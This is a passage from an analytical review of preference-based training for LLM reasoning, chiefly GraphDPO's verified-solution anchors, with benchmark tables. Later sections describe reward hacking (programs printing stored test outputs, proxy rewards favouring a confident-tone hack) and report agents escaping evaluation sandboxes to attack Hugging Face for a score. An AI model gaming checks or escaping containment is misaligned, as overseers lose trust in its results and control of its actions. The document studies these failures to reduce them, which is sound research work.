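| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
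| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

LUFFY boosts an improbable token whether it is a key step or just an odd choice of word. SORT boosts such a token only if the plan makes it more predictable. GraphDPO's anchor loss doesn't single out tokens by either improbability or the plan's effect on predictability.

Yan and colleagues trained on 45,000 problems with verified solutions from DeepSeek-R1. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they report an average gain of 6.4 points over earlier methods without outside solutions on six mathematics benchmarks, and of 6.2 points on tests outside mathematics. Later reruns by the developers of SORT and PICO give a mixed picture:

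| Model | Before training | GRPO | LUFFY | The developers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.8 | 21.9 | 14.7 | 23.9 (SORT) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.8 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 43.5 (SORT) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 65.8 | 68.8 | 63.1 | 69.8 (SORT) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.8 | 27.9 | 29.8 | 32.0 (PICO) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21.9 | 31.8 | 33.6 | 35.4 (PICO) |

The SORT rows average six mathematics benchmarks. The PICO rows average four mathematics benchmarks, only two of which are among those six, and two broader tests. LUFFY beat GRPO on both base models but left two of the three instruction-tuned models worse than before training. A model that already has a settled way of answering may lose more by imitating R1's long solutions. Duc and colleagues found that LUFFY's answers on Llama quickly grew longer, with no gain in accuracy. However, developers have an interest in their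 own method winning and may tune a rival's less carefully.

SORT scores between 1.0 and 2.4 points higher than GRPO. Duc and colleagues claim a gain of 2.0 points for Qwen3-4B, but their table shows 1.0. The variants they tested on Qwen2.5-7B help explain the gain. Weighting tokens by p alone, which gives improbable tokens almost no weight, scored 41.6 in mathematics and 48.3 on the broader tests. Weighting all tokens equally scored 42.2 and 45.5. Learning from improbable tokens therefore seems to help in mathematics but hurt on the broader tests. SORT's selective weights scored 43.5 and 50.1, the best result on both.

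## Does anchoring make answers more often correct?

In Liu and colleagues' experiments with GraphDPO, adding the verified solution raised accuracy by 0.33 percentage points on GSM8K, 1.47 on MATH-500 (a 500-problem version of the MATH test) and 0.83 on APPS. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, using the "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, for mathematics and the instruction-tuned version for programming.

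The training sets were small, with 7,473 problems for GSM8K, 1,000 for MATH and 1,644 for APPS. The preference-based methods sampled eight rollouts per prompt, and their scores are averages over several training runs. The untrained model and imitation training had one run each. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.89 | 32.80 | 44.22 |
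| Imitation of the verified solutions | 84.15 | 54.80 | 59.08 |
| GRPO | 85.59 | 84.00 | 68.67 |
| DPO | 87.05 | 82.70 | 68.35 |
| SPIN | 88.10 | 79.80 | 65.20 |
| PRO | 88.82 | 82.30 | 68.84 |
| LiPO | 89.65 | 85.40 | 68.96 |
| MPO | 89.98 | 84.50 | 67.72 |
| SWEPO | 91.29 | 85.00 | 67.38 |
| GraphDPO, no anchor | 92.42 ± 0.33 | 87.40 ± 0.20 | 72.93 ± 0.72 |
| GraphDPO, anchor | 92.75 ± 0.09 | 88.87 ± 0.61 | 73.76 ± 0.19 |

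PRO and LiPO strictly rank all the rollouts, while MPO and SWEPO compare groups of better and worse answers. The APPS figures are pass rates on hidden unit tests, which may differ from the share of fully correct programs.

The anchor accounts for just under 3 per cent of GraphDPO's total gain over the untrained model on each test. It accounts for a larger share of GraphDPO's lead over the best baseline, contributing 1.47 of the 3.47 points on MATH-500, 0.33 of 1.46 on GSM8K and 0.83 of 4.80 on APPS.

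Imitating the verified solutions was far less effective than learning from checked rollouts. On MATH-500, imitation reached 54.80, while GRPO reached 84.00 and GraphDPO 87.40 without using any worked solutions.

### How reliable is the gain?

Liu and colleagues don't give the number of runs, but the MATH-500 figures allow an estimate. The test has 500 problems, so each run's score must be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points. Given that, the reported averages and standard deviations require at least three runs for each version of GraphDPO and at least two for each baseline. If each version of GraphDPO had three runs, the scores must have been 87.2, 87.4 and 87.6 without the anchor, and 88.2, 89.0 and 89.4 with it.

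Every anchored run would then have beaten every unanchored one. If the anchor made no difference, that would happen by chance one time in 20. This is reasonable evidence of a real gain, although 1.47 points is only about seven problems. The 1-in-20 figure also accounts only for variation between runs, not for the choice of test problems.

The other two gains are less certain. On GSM8K, the gain is about four questions out of 1,319 and equals the standard deviation of the unanchored runs. On APPS, it is only slightly larger than that standard deviation.

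### Fewer rollouts, a larger gain

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts on GSM8K:

| K | Without anchor | With anchor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.78 | 91.81 | 3.03 |
| 4 | 92.04 | 92.12 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 92.13 | 92.65 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 92.42 | 92.75 | 0.33 |

The gain at K = 2 is about 40 questions, which fits the earlier calculation that anchors make many more groups informative when there are few rollouts. From K = 4 upwards, the gain is between one and seven questions, with no clear pattern. Elsewhere, the paper lists the unanchored scores for K = 2, 4 and 8 as single-seed results, so small differences in this table mean little.

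The model scored almost as well with two rollouts and an anchor as with four rollouts and no anchor. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so needing fewer of them could be the anchor's main practical benefit on easy problems. Liu and colleagues describe anchoring as a stabiliser for small K. They didn't repeat the comparison on MATH or APPS, where the untrained model fails more often and an anchor might help at larger K too.

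Another test added the same solutions to PRO on GSM8K with eight rollouts. Accuracy went from 88.7% to 88.3% with a single seed, a difference of about five questions. This shows that a verified solution doesn't automatically improve a method that ranks rollouts. But GraphDPO also gained little from the anchor with eight rollouts, so a test with two would have been more informative. PRO also needs a strict order, so it must rank the solution above or below equally correct rollouts, and the harm from that ordering could offset any benefit from the solution.

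In the anchor-weight trials mentioned earlier, very small or very large starting weights gave slightly lower accuracy. The main GSM8K run used a starting weight in the range that worked best. Liu and colleagues don't mention a separate validation set. If they chose this weight by its test accuracy, part of the 0.33-point gain may come from that choice.

### Where the rest of the improvement comes from

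The comparison between GraphDPO and PRO is meant to isolate the effect of the graph loss. On GSM8K, with one matched seed, PRO scored 86.7, 88.3 and 88.7 with two, four and eight rollouts. GraphDPO without an anchor scored 88.78, 92.04 and 92.42 at the same rollout counts, so extra rollouts alone do not explain its lead.

Ties probably explain much of the gap. With two rollouts (K = 2), the two losses differ only when the answers tie, because PRO still ranks one above the other. If everything else in the training was the same, the 2.08-point gap at K = 2 comes from not ranking tied answers arbitrarily.

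The DPO baseline trained on the best and worst of eight answers and averaged 87.05. GraphDPO with two rollouts also trains on at most one pair per prompt and has fewer chances to find both a right and a wrong answer, yet it scored 88.78. Differences in how the two programs handle ties, or in their other settings, may therefore affect the score more than the anchor does at K = 8.

Liu and colleagues credit the depth of the graph for gains on APPS, where pass rates can form several classes, but not on GSM8K and MATH, where answers are only right or wrong. They grouped 400 test problems by the number of classes in the untrained model's rollouts. GraphDPO improved on that model by 16.8 points for problems with two classes, 25.9 for three and 36.2 for four or more.

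This is weak evidence that deeper graphs help. The two-class group has 329 problems, but by the paper's count about 212 of the 400 had only one class, so the group must include them. The untrained model probably already solved some of those every time, leaving no room for improvement. The top group has only 13 problems. The average improvement over all 400 is about 19 points, compared with about 29 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The analysis also compares GraphDPO only with the untrained model, so it can't show whether another training method would have improved less on the same problems.

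### Learning to finish in time

The large gains on MATH may reflect response length more than mathematical ability. Liu and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens on GSM8K and 2,000 on MATH. A thinking model that reaches the cap before giving its final answer fails the check, even if its reasoning is sound. Qwen, the model's developer, says this version thinks longer than its predecessor and recommends 32,768 tokens for most queries and 81,920 for very hard problems, such as those in mathematics competitions.

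The paper lists the caps among its training settings and doesn't state a separate limit for testing. But it says all methods used identical decoding settings on GSM8K, and the untrained model's score of 32.80 on MATH-500 would be hard to explain without a tight limit.

Qwen's model card gives no MATH-500 score for comparison. The closest figure for this model is 96.4, with up to 32,000 tokens, which Red Hat's *Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507.w4a16* (2025), the model card for a compressed version, lists for the original. It is unclear whether this score is for MATH-500, because the row is labeled as only the hardest level of MATH, while the listed command runs MATH-500. The score is plausible for MATH-500, since the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 96.8 on that test for a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family in thinking mode.

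If 96.4 is about right, the cap lowered the untrained model's score by about 64 points. GraphDPO with an anchor recovered 56 of those points, but its score of 88.87 is still below the untrained model's score when the cap didn't limit it.

Other thinking models also lose many points under tight token limits. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that a 1,024-token limit cut the original Qwen3-4B's accuracy on basic mathematics from 81.90 to 31.73. This happens to large models too. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-Next-80B, which has 20 times as many parameters, scored only 49.4 on MATH with a budget of about 2,000 tokens.

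*The Coupling Tax* (2026) measures unfinished reasoning more directly. Qwen3-8B first tries each MATH-500 problem without extended thinking, and gets a thinking budget only on the 284 problems that this attempt doesn't settle. The model finished thinking within 2,048 tokens on 25 of these problems, and within 4,096 tokens on 127.

A model cut off by the token cap may already be able to give the right answer. *ThinkBit* (2026) reports a test that stops Qwen3-1.7B after a fixed number of thinking tokens and asks for an answer. The model scored 77.0 on MATH-500 when stopped at 2,000 tokens, and 90.2 when it could finish by itself within 32,000. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which is more than twice as large, might also score at least 77 if asked for an answer at the cap. If so, finishing in time could explain at least 44 of the 54.6 points that GraphDPO gained on MATH-500 without an anchor.

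Training can teach a model to be brief at little cost in accuracy:

- With a cap of 2,560 tokens and a forced answer, Qwen3-4B scored 80.77 in *Settle* (2026). After training to stop once further reasoning was no longer useful, it scored 93.71 at almost the same average length.
- In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training shortened Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 answers to about 1,300 tokens. Accuracy had peaked at about 94.5 per cent earlier in the run, and the researchers chose the final point as the last one before a significant loss.
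- A 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) solved 3.6 per cent of MATH500 with a 1,024-token limit and no control of its length. With length control, it solved 51.81 per cent using about 1,042 tokens on average.

A loss can shorten answers without an explicit length penalty. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) finds that keeping moderately easy problems in the training data is enough to shorten a 4-billion-parameter model's answers. A cap on response length also encourages brevity, because the verifier fails every rollout that doesn't reach an answer. Every method that trains on checked rollouts therefore trains the model to finish within the cap, which probably explains why even the weakest of these methods scored 79.80 on MATH-500.

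The anchor may also train the model to write shorter answers. Textbook solutions are usually much shorter than a thinking model's reasoning, and they always reach an answer. When an anchor ranks above a rollout that ran out of tokens, the comparison rewards brevity as well as correctness. Imitation training on these solutions raised MATH-500 accuracy by 22 points, although it gives the model no feedback on its own mistakes. Learning to write shorter answers would explain much of that increase, and could also explain the anchor's 1.47-point gain.

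Finishing more answers helps a user with a strict token limit, but it isn't evidence that the model can solve harder mathematics. Liu and colleagues report neither answer lengths nor the share of unfinished answers. Testing the trained models with a limit of 32,000 tokens would show whether the anchor, or GraphDPO itself, still helps when every model has enough tokens to finish.

The APPS results are less exposed to this problem because they came from the instruction-tuned model with a cap of 7,000 tokens. GraphDPO's lead over the baselines on APPS is therefore better evidence that the graph loss improves the answers themselves. The anchor accounts for only 0.83 points of that lead, and that figure is uncertain.

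### One model family and a favourable format

All these experiments used Qwen3-4B models, so it isn't known whether the anchor would help a larger model or one from another family. No independent replication of GraphDPO seems to have appeared since the paper's first version in May 2026. In the experiments described earlier, Zhou and colleagues also found gains from expert solutions, but they added the solutions to GRPO through an imitation loss.

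Liu and colleagues caution that placing the mathematics solutions between the model's thinking markers may make the anchor look more useful than it would be with unfamiliar text. They say this format brings the solutions close to what the model would write. The markers probably bring them closer, but a short textbook solution still differs from the long reasoning this model normally produces. Liu and colleagues don't report how likely the model found the solutions, with or without the markers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

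### How much do correctness labels contribute?

Anchoring relies on the idea that it matters whether the top-ranked answer is correct. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested how much correctness matters in ordinary preference pairs. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, with DPO on answers that the smaller Nemotron-4B had written to 3,500 mathematics problems. From these problems they built four training sets, which differed in whether the chosen and rejected answers were correct. The table gives the results on science and other technical subjects, which the training data didn't cover:

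| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 57.26% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57.09% |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72% |
| Wrong | Correct | 56.63% |

Reversing all the labels lowered the score by only 0.63 points. On mathematics, the four models scored between 71.9 and 73.0 per cent, against about 71.1 before training. The model trained to prefer correct answers to wrong ones did best, and the one trained to prefer some wrong answers to other wrong answers did worst. Even training a model to prefer wrong answers to correct ones improved its score slightly. Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness contributes to what the model learns but is not the main factor.

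The choice of labels may play a larger role in Lee and colleagues' mathematics results. Training on the best set of labels gained about 1.9 points and training on the worst about 0.8, so the choice accounts for more than half of the largest gain. But all the differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. The learning rate was a fortieth of the peak rate that Liu and colleagues used on MATH and APPS, so training may have changed the models very little. Lee and colleagues also kept the best-performing checkpoint from before convergence. If they judged performance on the test benchmarks, this would tend to make every trained model score higher than the untrained one.

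In the table, a wrong rejected answer added about 0.5 points on average, while a correct chosen answer added about 0.13. Taken at face value, this suggests that anchors help little, since they supply a correct chosen answer.

But the experiment doesn't test anchors, because Nemotron-4B wrote every answer and no outside solutions were added. A problem also needed at least two correct and two wrong answers among the model's eight to supply all four kinds of pair. This excludes problems on which every attempt fails, where an anchor is most useful.

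Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is closer to anchoring because the chosen answers came from increasingly capable models. The rejected answers always came from s1-3B, a weak reasoning model. Another model rated how well each step followed from the last on a five-point scale, and the gap between chosen and rejected answers grew from 0.96 to 2.08 as the source of the chosen answers changed from s1-7B to Nemotron-49B. Accuracy on mathematics hardly changed, while accuracy on science and programming rose. Unchecked pairs from s1-7B and s1-3B also improved accuracy on mathematics about as much as verified pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

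A model can therefore learn from better reasoning even when nobody has checked the final answers. Verified solutions also tend to be better organised than failed rollouts, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments they were probably shorter. Liu and colleagues did not compare them with inserted solutions of similar length and style that reach a wrong answer, so their experiments don't show how much correctness itself helps.

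## Does anchoring reduce reward hacking?

Liu and colleagues did not measure reward hacking, so their experiments with GraphDPO don't show whether an anchor reduces it. They address it only in preparing the APPS data. They found that the example inputs and outputs in APPS problem descriptions were identical to the hidden unit tests that grade the programs. A program could therefore pass without solving the problem, by storing the examples and printing the output listed for each input. To prevent this, they deleted the examples from the training and test problems.

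The deletion makes the pass rates more trustworthy, but it also removes an easy hack, so the pass rates can't show whether an anchor would have prevented it. The mathematics results don't show whether anchoring reduces reward hacking either. They come from the same kind of final-answer check used in training, so a policy that learned more lucky tricks like rollout B's would score higher.

Whether an anchor could help depends on why the hack ranks highly. A verifier may have wrongly accepted it, or an imperfect reward may score it above better answers.

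### A hack that passes the verifier

Suppose the APPS descriptions still included the examples and one rollout printed stored outputs. It would pass every test and tie with the verified program, so the anchor's loss would not penalize it. The hack's own loss would favor it over the failing programs as strongly as if it were an honest program.

In the fraction problem, the lucky rollout B ties with A and the textbook solution T, above C and D. At equal scores, A and B each get an upward push of 0.33. Adding T doesn't change this under the total-loss equation, but under the code, with an anchor weight λ of 2.5, it reduces each push to 0.15 because T accounts for more than half of the total. The anchor then slows the hack's growth, but it slows the honest answer A by the same amount.

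In a simplified policy, each answer has one adjustable number, and the policy gets probabilities by exponentiating these numbers and dividing each result by their total. The anchor loss changes only the numbers for T, C and D, so the ratio of B's probability to A's stays the same. In a real model, answers share parameters, so an update towards T may also favour other answers that divide correctly, which would help A more than B. This spillover is the main way an anchor could work against a hack that passes the check, and its strength is unknown.

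The anchor also stops having any effect once the policy hacks reliably, because a group with no failing rollouts has no loss. When 95 per cent of rollouts pass, whether legitimately or not, 66 per cent of groups of eight give no training signal, and this rises to 92 per cent of groups when 99 per cent of rollouts pass.

An anchor is more likely to reduce hacking earlier in training. In the exact solution of the penalised reward problem behind DPO, two answers with equal reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference policy. Suppose the model solves a hard prompt honestly 1 per cent of the time and hacks the tests 5 per cent of the time. Training on the verifier alone would keep that five-to-one ratio, so 83 per cent of passing answers would be hacks. If an anchor taught the honest method first, the share of honest solutions might be higher, but the model would have to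 learn that method from text to which it assigns low probability.

Ranking T above every rollout penalises the hack, but when scores are equal, no value of λ raises A while lowering B. The anchor loss pushes each of the four rollouts down by λ/5, so under the equation A and B get the same net push of 1/3 − λ/5. Both rise with λ = 1 and fall with λ = 2.5.

SPIN and plain imitation go further, because both train the policy to match the examples. If they fully succeeded, they would eliminate any hack that the examples lack, along with every correct method that the policy found for itself.

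Distinguishing A from B requires information that the final-answer check doesn't provide, such as the result of a second check on the working. If the second check rejected B, the graph would contain an arrow from A to B even without an anchor. T would help mainly in a group such as B, C and D, where no rollout has sound working.

### A hack that a fallible reward overrates

The loss needs only a ranking, so a developer could also build a preference graph from a learned reward model's scores, which would suit tasks such as writing or giving advice. Liu and colleagues tested only verifiers. With a reward model, a hack can rank above honest answers instead of tying with them.

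*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best honest answer | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
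| Middling answer | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A developer who checked this reward on ordinary samples would see no sign of a problem. The hack is rare and the reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so reward and quality are positively correlated. Gans shows that as the penalty for moving away from the starting policy weakens, a policy that maximises the reward ends up writing only the hack, and expected quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

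The next table fills in the steps between, using his formula with β as the strength of the penalty. These values are new calculations.

| β | Best honest answer | Middling answer | Hack | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.55 |
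| 0.002 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

As β decreases, the quality of answers first rises and then falls. It rises while most of the change comes from replacing middling answers with good ones. After that, only the best answer and the hack remain, and quality falls because the reward wrongly ranks the hack higher. *Correlated Proxies* defines hacking as ending up with lower true reward than the starting policy. By that definition, hacking begins here only when β drops below about 0.008, by which point the hack accounts for about 31 per cent of answers.

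### Adding an anchor to the three answers

Suppose a group contains one answer of each type, and a developer places a verified solution above all three. The pushes that follow are new calculations from GraphDPO's formulas, and neither Gans nor Liu and colleagues give them.

The graph ranks the hack first, the best honest answer second and the middling one third. When their scores are equal, the hack's loss pushes the hack up by 2/3 and each of the others down by 1/3. The best honest answer's loss pushes it up by 1/2. Averaged, the two losses push the hack up by 1/3 and the best honest answer up by 1/12. The anchor loss pushes all three answers down by λ/4.

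| λ | Hack, equation | Best honest answer, equation | Hack, code | Best honest answer, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.33 | +0.08 | +0.33 | +0.08 |
| 1 | +0.08 | −0.17 | +0.14 | −0.03 |
| 4/3 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| 2.5 | −0.29 | −0.54 | +0.01 | −0.10 |
| 8/3 | −0.33 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.11 |

Under the equation, the hack rises until λ exceeds 4/3. By then the best honest answer is already falling, and its net push is 0.25 below the hack's at every λ. Under the code, the hack rises until λ exceeds 8/3. The gap between the two answers shrinks as λ grows, but the honest answer always does worse. Liu and colleagues' GSM8K schedule lowers λ from 2.5 to 1, so in this example the code would push the hack up throughout. Their rule for choosing the starting weight gives 0.75 to 1 for three rollouts, which is too low to stop the hack under either formula.

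These figures hold only while the scores are equal. If the hack's score has risen to 1 and the others are still at zero, the anchor's downward push falls mostly on the hack. With λ = 1, the equation then gives net pushes of −0.26 on the hack and −0.03 on the best honest answer, so the hack's lead shrinks. This effect weakens as the anchor's own score rises. When that score reaches 5, the pushes are +0.19 on the hack and +0.14 on the best honest answer, so the hack's lead grows again. The combined loss approaches zero only if the scores separate with the anchor highest, followed by the hack, the best honest answer and the middling answer, and a better anchor would not change that order.

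Part of the problem is that the graph doesn't account for how narrow the hack's lead is. The hack's proxy reward is only 0.02 higher than the best honest answer's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge would therefore prefer the hack 50.5 per cent of the time, but the graph represents the preference as certain. Liu and colleagues' general definition allows each arrow a weight between 0 and 1, so that uncertain comparisons count for less, but they leave weighted graphs to future work. Setting the weight of the arrow from the hack to the best honest answer to zero would give the two equal pushes.

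GRPO uses the size of the rewards. It gives the hack an advantage of +0.84 and the best honest answer +0.56. Adding a verified solution with a reward of 1 to the group lowers these to −0.23 and −0.34. GRPO then discourages both answers, and the honest one still has the lower advantage.

This assumes that the verified solution ranks first. GraphDPO's code ranks it by its grade, so if a reward model did the grading, the solution would need more than 0.64 to outrank the hack. At 0.62, the reward of the best honest answer in this example, it would rank below the hack, and training would favor the hack over a solution known to be correct. To prevent this, a developer would have to override the reward model's grade for the anchor.

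### Over-optimisation without an anchor

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall. Human judgments are expensive to collect in bulk, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in their place. They trained a second, proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, then tracked the gold score as they optimised against the proxy, either with reinforcement learning or by sampling several answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. The relation between optimisation and gold score had a different mathematical form for each method, but in both cases its coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model.

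DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Over-optimisation appeared consistently across different limits on how far the policy could move from its reference model. The researchers lacked the computing power to test larger models.

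GraphDPO belongs to the same family of losses, and the four-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained falls within that size range. GraphDPO's KL term probably does little to restrain the policy. If a developer replaced the verifier with human or reward-model preferences, we should expect over-optimisation by default. None of these experiments included verified solutions, so they show that over-optimisation occurs but not how an anchor affects it.

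### When imitation guards against a bad reward

There is a theoretical reason to think that good examples can limit over-optimisation. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) trains the policy against a deliberately pessimistic reward. It values a policy π at

min over r of { η · E[r(x, a) − r(x, b) − β · KL] + L_D(r) }.

Here a is an answer from the policy, b is an answer from a fixed baseline policy, KL is the policy's divergence from the reference policy, and L_D(r) measures how badly the reward r fits the comparisons. The constant η sets the degree of pessimism. The minimum selects a reward that fits the data reasonably well but scores the policy as low as possible relative to the baseline. If the comparisons provide little information about some strange answer, this reward can rate it low, and then training does not push the policy towards it.

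The paper's subtitle states that the ordinary imitation loss does this job implicitly, and DPO's own formula shows why. Assume that the maximisation over policies and the minimisation over rewards can change places. For a fixed reward, the best policy achieves an expected reward, after the penalty, of β log Z(x). The reward of the baseline answer is β log Z(x) plus that answer's score. Subtracting the second from the first leaves minus the score, or −β log(π(b|x) / π_ref(b|x)). The reference policy is frozen, so its part is a constant. What remains to minimise is

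L_DPO − ηβ · E[log π(b|x)].

This is the DPO loss plus an imitation loss on the baseline answers. If those answers are verified solutions, it becomes the pair loss with the likelihood term discussed earlier, and the weight w equals ηβ. A larger w means more pessimism about answers the data don't support.

Pessimism protects against gaps in the data, so it helps much less with a hack that the raters like than with one that nobody has rated. In Gans's example, the reward consistently ranks the hack above the best honest answer. Comparisons labelled by that reward favour the hack however many a developer collects, and any reward that fits them well must do the same.

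GraphDPO has no imitation loss, and we can't assume the guarantee holds for its anchor loss. In the simplified policy with one number per answer, imitating T lowers every other answer's number in proportion to that answer's probability. A hack that the policy writes 90 per cent of the time therefore gets most of the decrease, even if it passes the verifier. The anchor loss doesn't change the number of a hack that passes the verifier. But imitation would lower the number of an equally common honest answer just as much, so it has the same drawback as ranking T above everything.

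### Aiming for the demonstration's reward

Good examples can also change the training objective. *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calibrates the reward to demonstrations. It trains the policy to get a reward close to that of the demonstration for the same prompt, instead of the highest reward possible. Once the policy reaches that level, increasing the proxy reward further has no benefit under the training objective.

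This can reverse the outcome for Gans's three answers. If the demonstration has a proxy reward of 0.62, the best honest answer matches the target exactly, while the hack misses it by 0.02 and the middling answer by 0.14. Strong optimisation then leads to the best honest answer, which has a quality of 0.9, instead of the hack. But the margin is thin. If the reward model rates the demonstration above 0.63, the hack is closest to the target again.

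An anchor and a calibrated reward both use the demonstration, but the anchor only ranks it above the other answers and leaves their order to the reward, while calibration changes that order. Calibration can't help with a hack that passes a right-or-wrong check, because the hack and the demonstration then both have a reward of 1.

### Repairing the reward itself

More recent work tries to correct the reward where the policy exploits it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that a person wrote by hand. One of their examples is a traffic system that rewards high average speed. Vehicles could raise the average by blocking the on-ramps to a highway, which keeps other cars off the road. Their method, PBRR, repeats a short cycle:

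1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Pair its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which may be mediocre but doesn't exploit the reward.
3. Ask which behaviour is better.
4. Fit a correction to the reward from the answers, and start again.

When a judge prefers the reference behaviour but the reward is higher for the hack, the correction could raise the reference behaviour's reward or lower the hack's. PBRR penalises changes to the preferred behaviour's reward, so it mostly lowers the hack's. Where the original reward already matches the judge's preference, a second penalty discourages any correction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues justify this by arguing that most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high for some behaviour. Both penalties weaken over the cycles, in case that assumption is wrong.

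On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, PBRR matched or beat every baseline and needed substantially fewer preferences than methods that learn a reward from scratch. The benchmarks are sequential decision tasks, not language tasks, and the preferences came from a Bradley–Terry model rather than from people.

The reference policy acts similarly to an anchor, but the comparison is built into the reward. In Gans's example, lowering the hack's reward by more than 0.02 is enough to rank the best honest answer first. In the fraction problem, a person who compared T with B would see that striking out digits is invalid. A reward trained on that judgement could penalise the trick on other fractions, including in prompts without a verified solution. An anchor trains the policy on T but leaves the reward unchanged, so the same trick still earns full reward on the next prompt.

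*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) trains two language models to search for errors in the reward. One writes an answer, and the other writes an alternative meant to make several preference models disagree about which is better. The goal is to find comparisons on which the preference models' average prediction reverses a clear human preference. Training uses disagreement as a substitute because human preferences aren't available for newly written answers. In small experiments with a synthetic judge, the trained models produced more of these reversals than the untrained ones did.

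Disagreement between preference models does not reveal errors they all share, as Formenti and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing answers with a verified solution could reveal some of these errors. If a preference model ranks an answer known to be wrong above the verified solution, it has made an error that can be identified without another human label. This works only when the prompt has a verified solution and a reliable check can identify the wrong answer. Formenti and colleagues did not test this approach.

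Their paper opens with a recent sign that the underlying problem persists. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal evaluations of its frontier models, agents that should have stayed in isolated environments reached the public internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in pursuit of the evaluation's score. The incident shows that capable models can pursue a score in ways its designers never considered, and a list of correct solutions doesn't cover most of those ways. Because it happened in an evaluation, it doesn't reveal which training signals contributed to the behaviour.

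### Correct answers can still teach hacking

A 2025 experiment gives some reason to think that training on verified solutions can make reward hacking worse. In the LessWrong post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout had a model write solutions to programming problems under a prompt that encouraged it to hack the tests. They discarded every solution that did so, then trained the model on the honest ones with the encouragement removed from the prompt. The trained model became more inclined to hack, and this could happen even when the training and test problems came from the same distribution.

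The training set had only 146 examples. A language model screened the solutions for hacks, and the researchers also read many of them. They found two or three special-cased solutions that the model had missed, and removed those too. A few undetected hacks could still have affected the result, but the manual check makes that less likely.

A more interesting possibility is that training on the reasoning that came before the solutions taught the model to think about the tests, even though every final program was honest. According to an analysis added to *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 per cent noted that one of the tests was wrong. This explanation is incomplete if the texts that never mention tests also contribute to reward hacking, and these figures alone don't separate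 the effects of the two groups.

For anchors, the risk depends on who wrote the solution. A textbook solution to 16/64 contains no reasoning about a grader. A stronger model's solution may contain a lot of reasoning, and a final-answer check would accept it whatever the reasoning contains. As in this experiment, the model writes Zhou and colleagues' self-explanations under one prompt and trains on them under another. In principle, this could teach a model to reason towards an answer it has guessed instead of working it out. That is a conjecture, since the experiment used a prompt that explicitly encouraged hacking and trained by imitation, without ranking anything above wrong answers.

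### A test that would settle more

*Steering RL Training*, a project posted on the Alignment Forum, uses a design that would suit a test of anchoring. It trains models in an environment with a known loophole and tests interventions against hacking. It also trains a comparison model in a version without the loophole. To succeed, an intervention must keep hacking at or below the comparison model's level and perform at least as well. The performance requirement matters for anchoring because ranking a verified solution above every rollout could suppress honest answers along with hacks.

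APPS already contains a suitable loophole in the examples that Liu and colleagues deleted. A researcher could put them back, grade programs on those same tests during training, and hold out other tests. Training with and without the leak, and with and without an anchor, would take four runs. The measure of hacking would be the share of programs that pass the leaked tests but fail the held-out ones. The researcher should record this share from the start of training, because an anchor graded by the leaked tests is most likely to work before the policy discovers the stored-output trick, and it loses its signal once nearly every rollout uses that trick.

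## What happens when the verified solution is wrong or missing?

The examples so far have assumed that the verified solution is correct. But "verified" means only that the solution passed some check, and each of the usual checks can miss errors.

### What each check establishes

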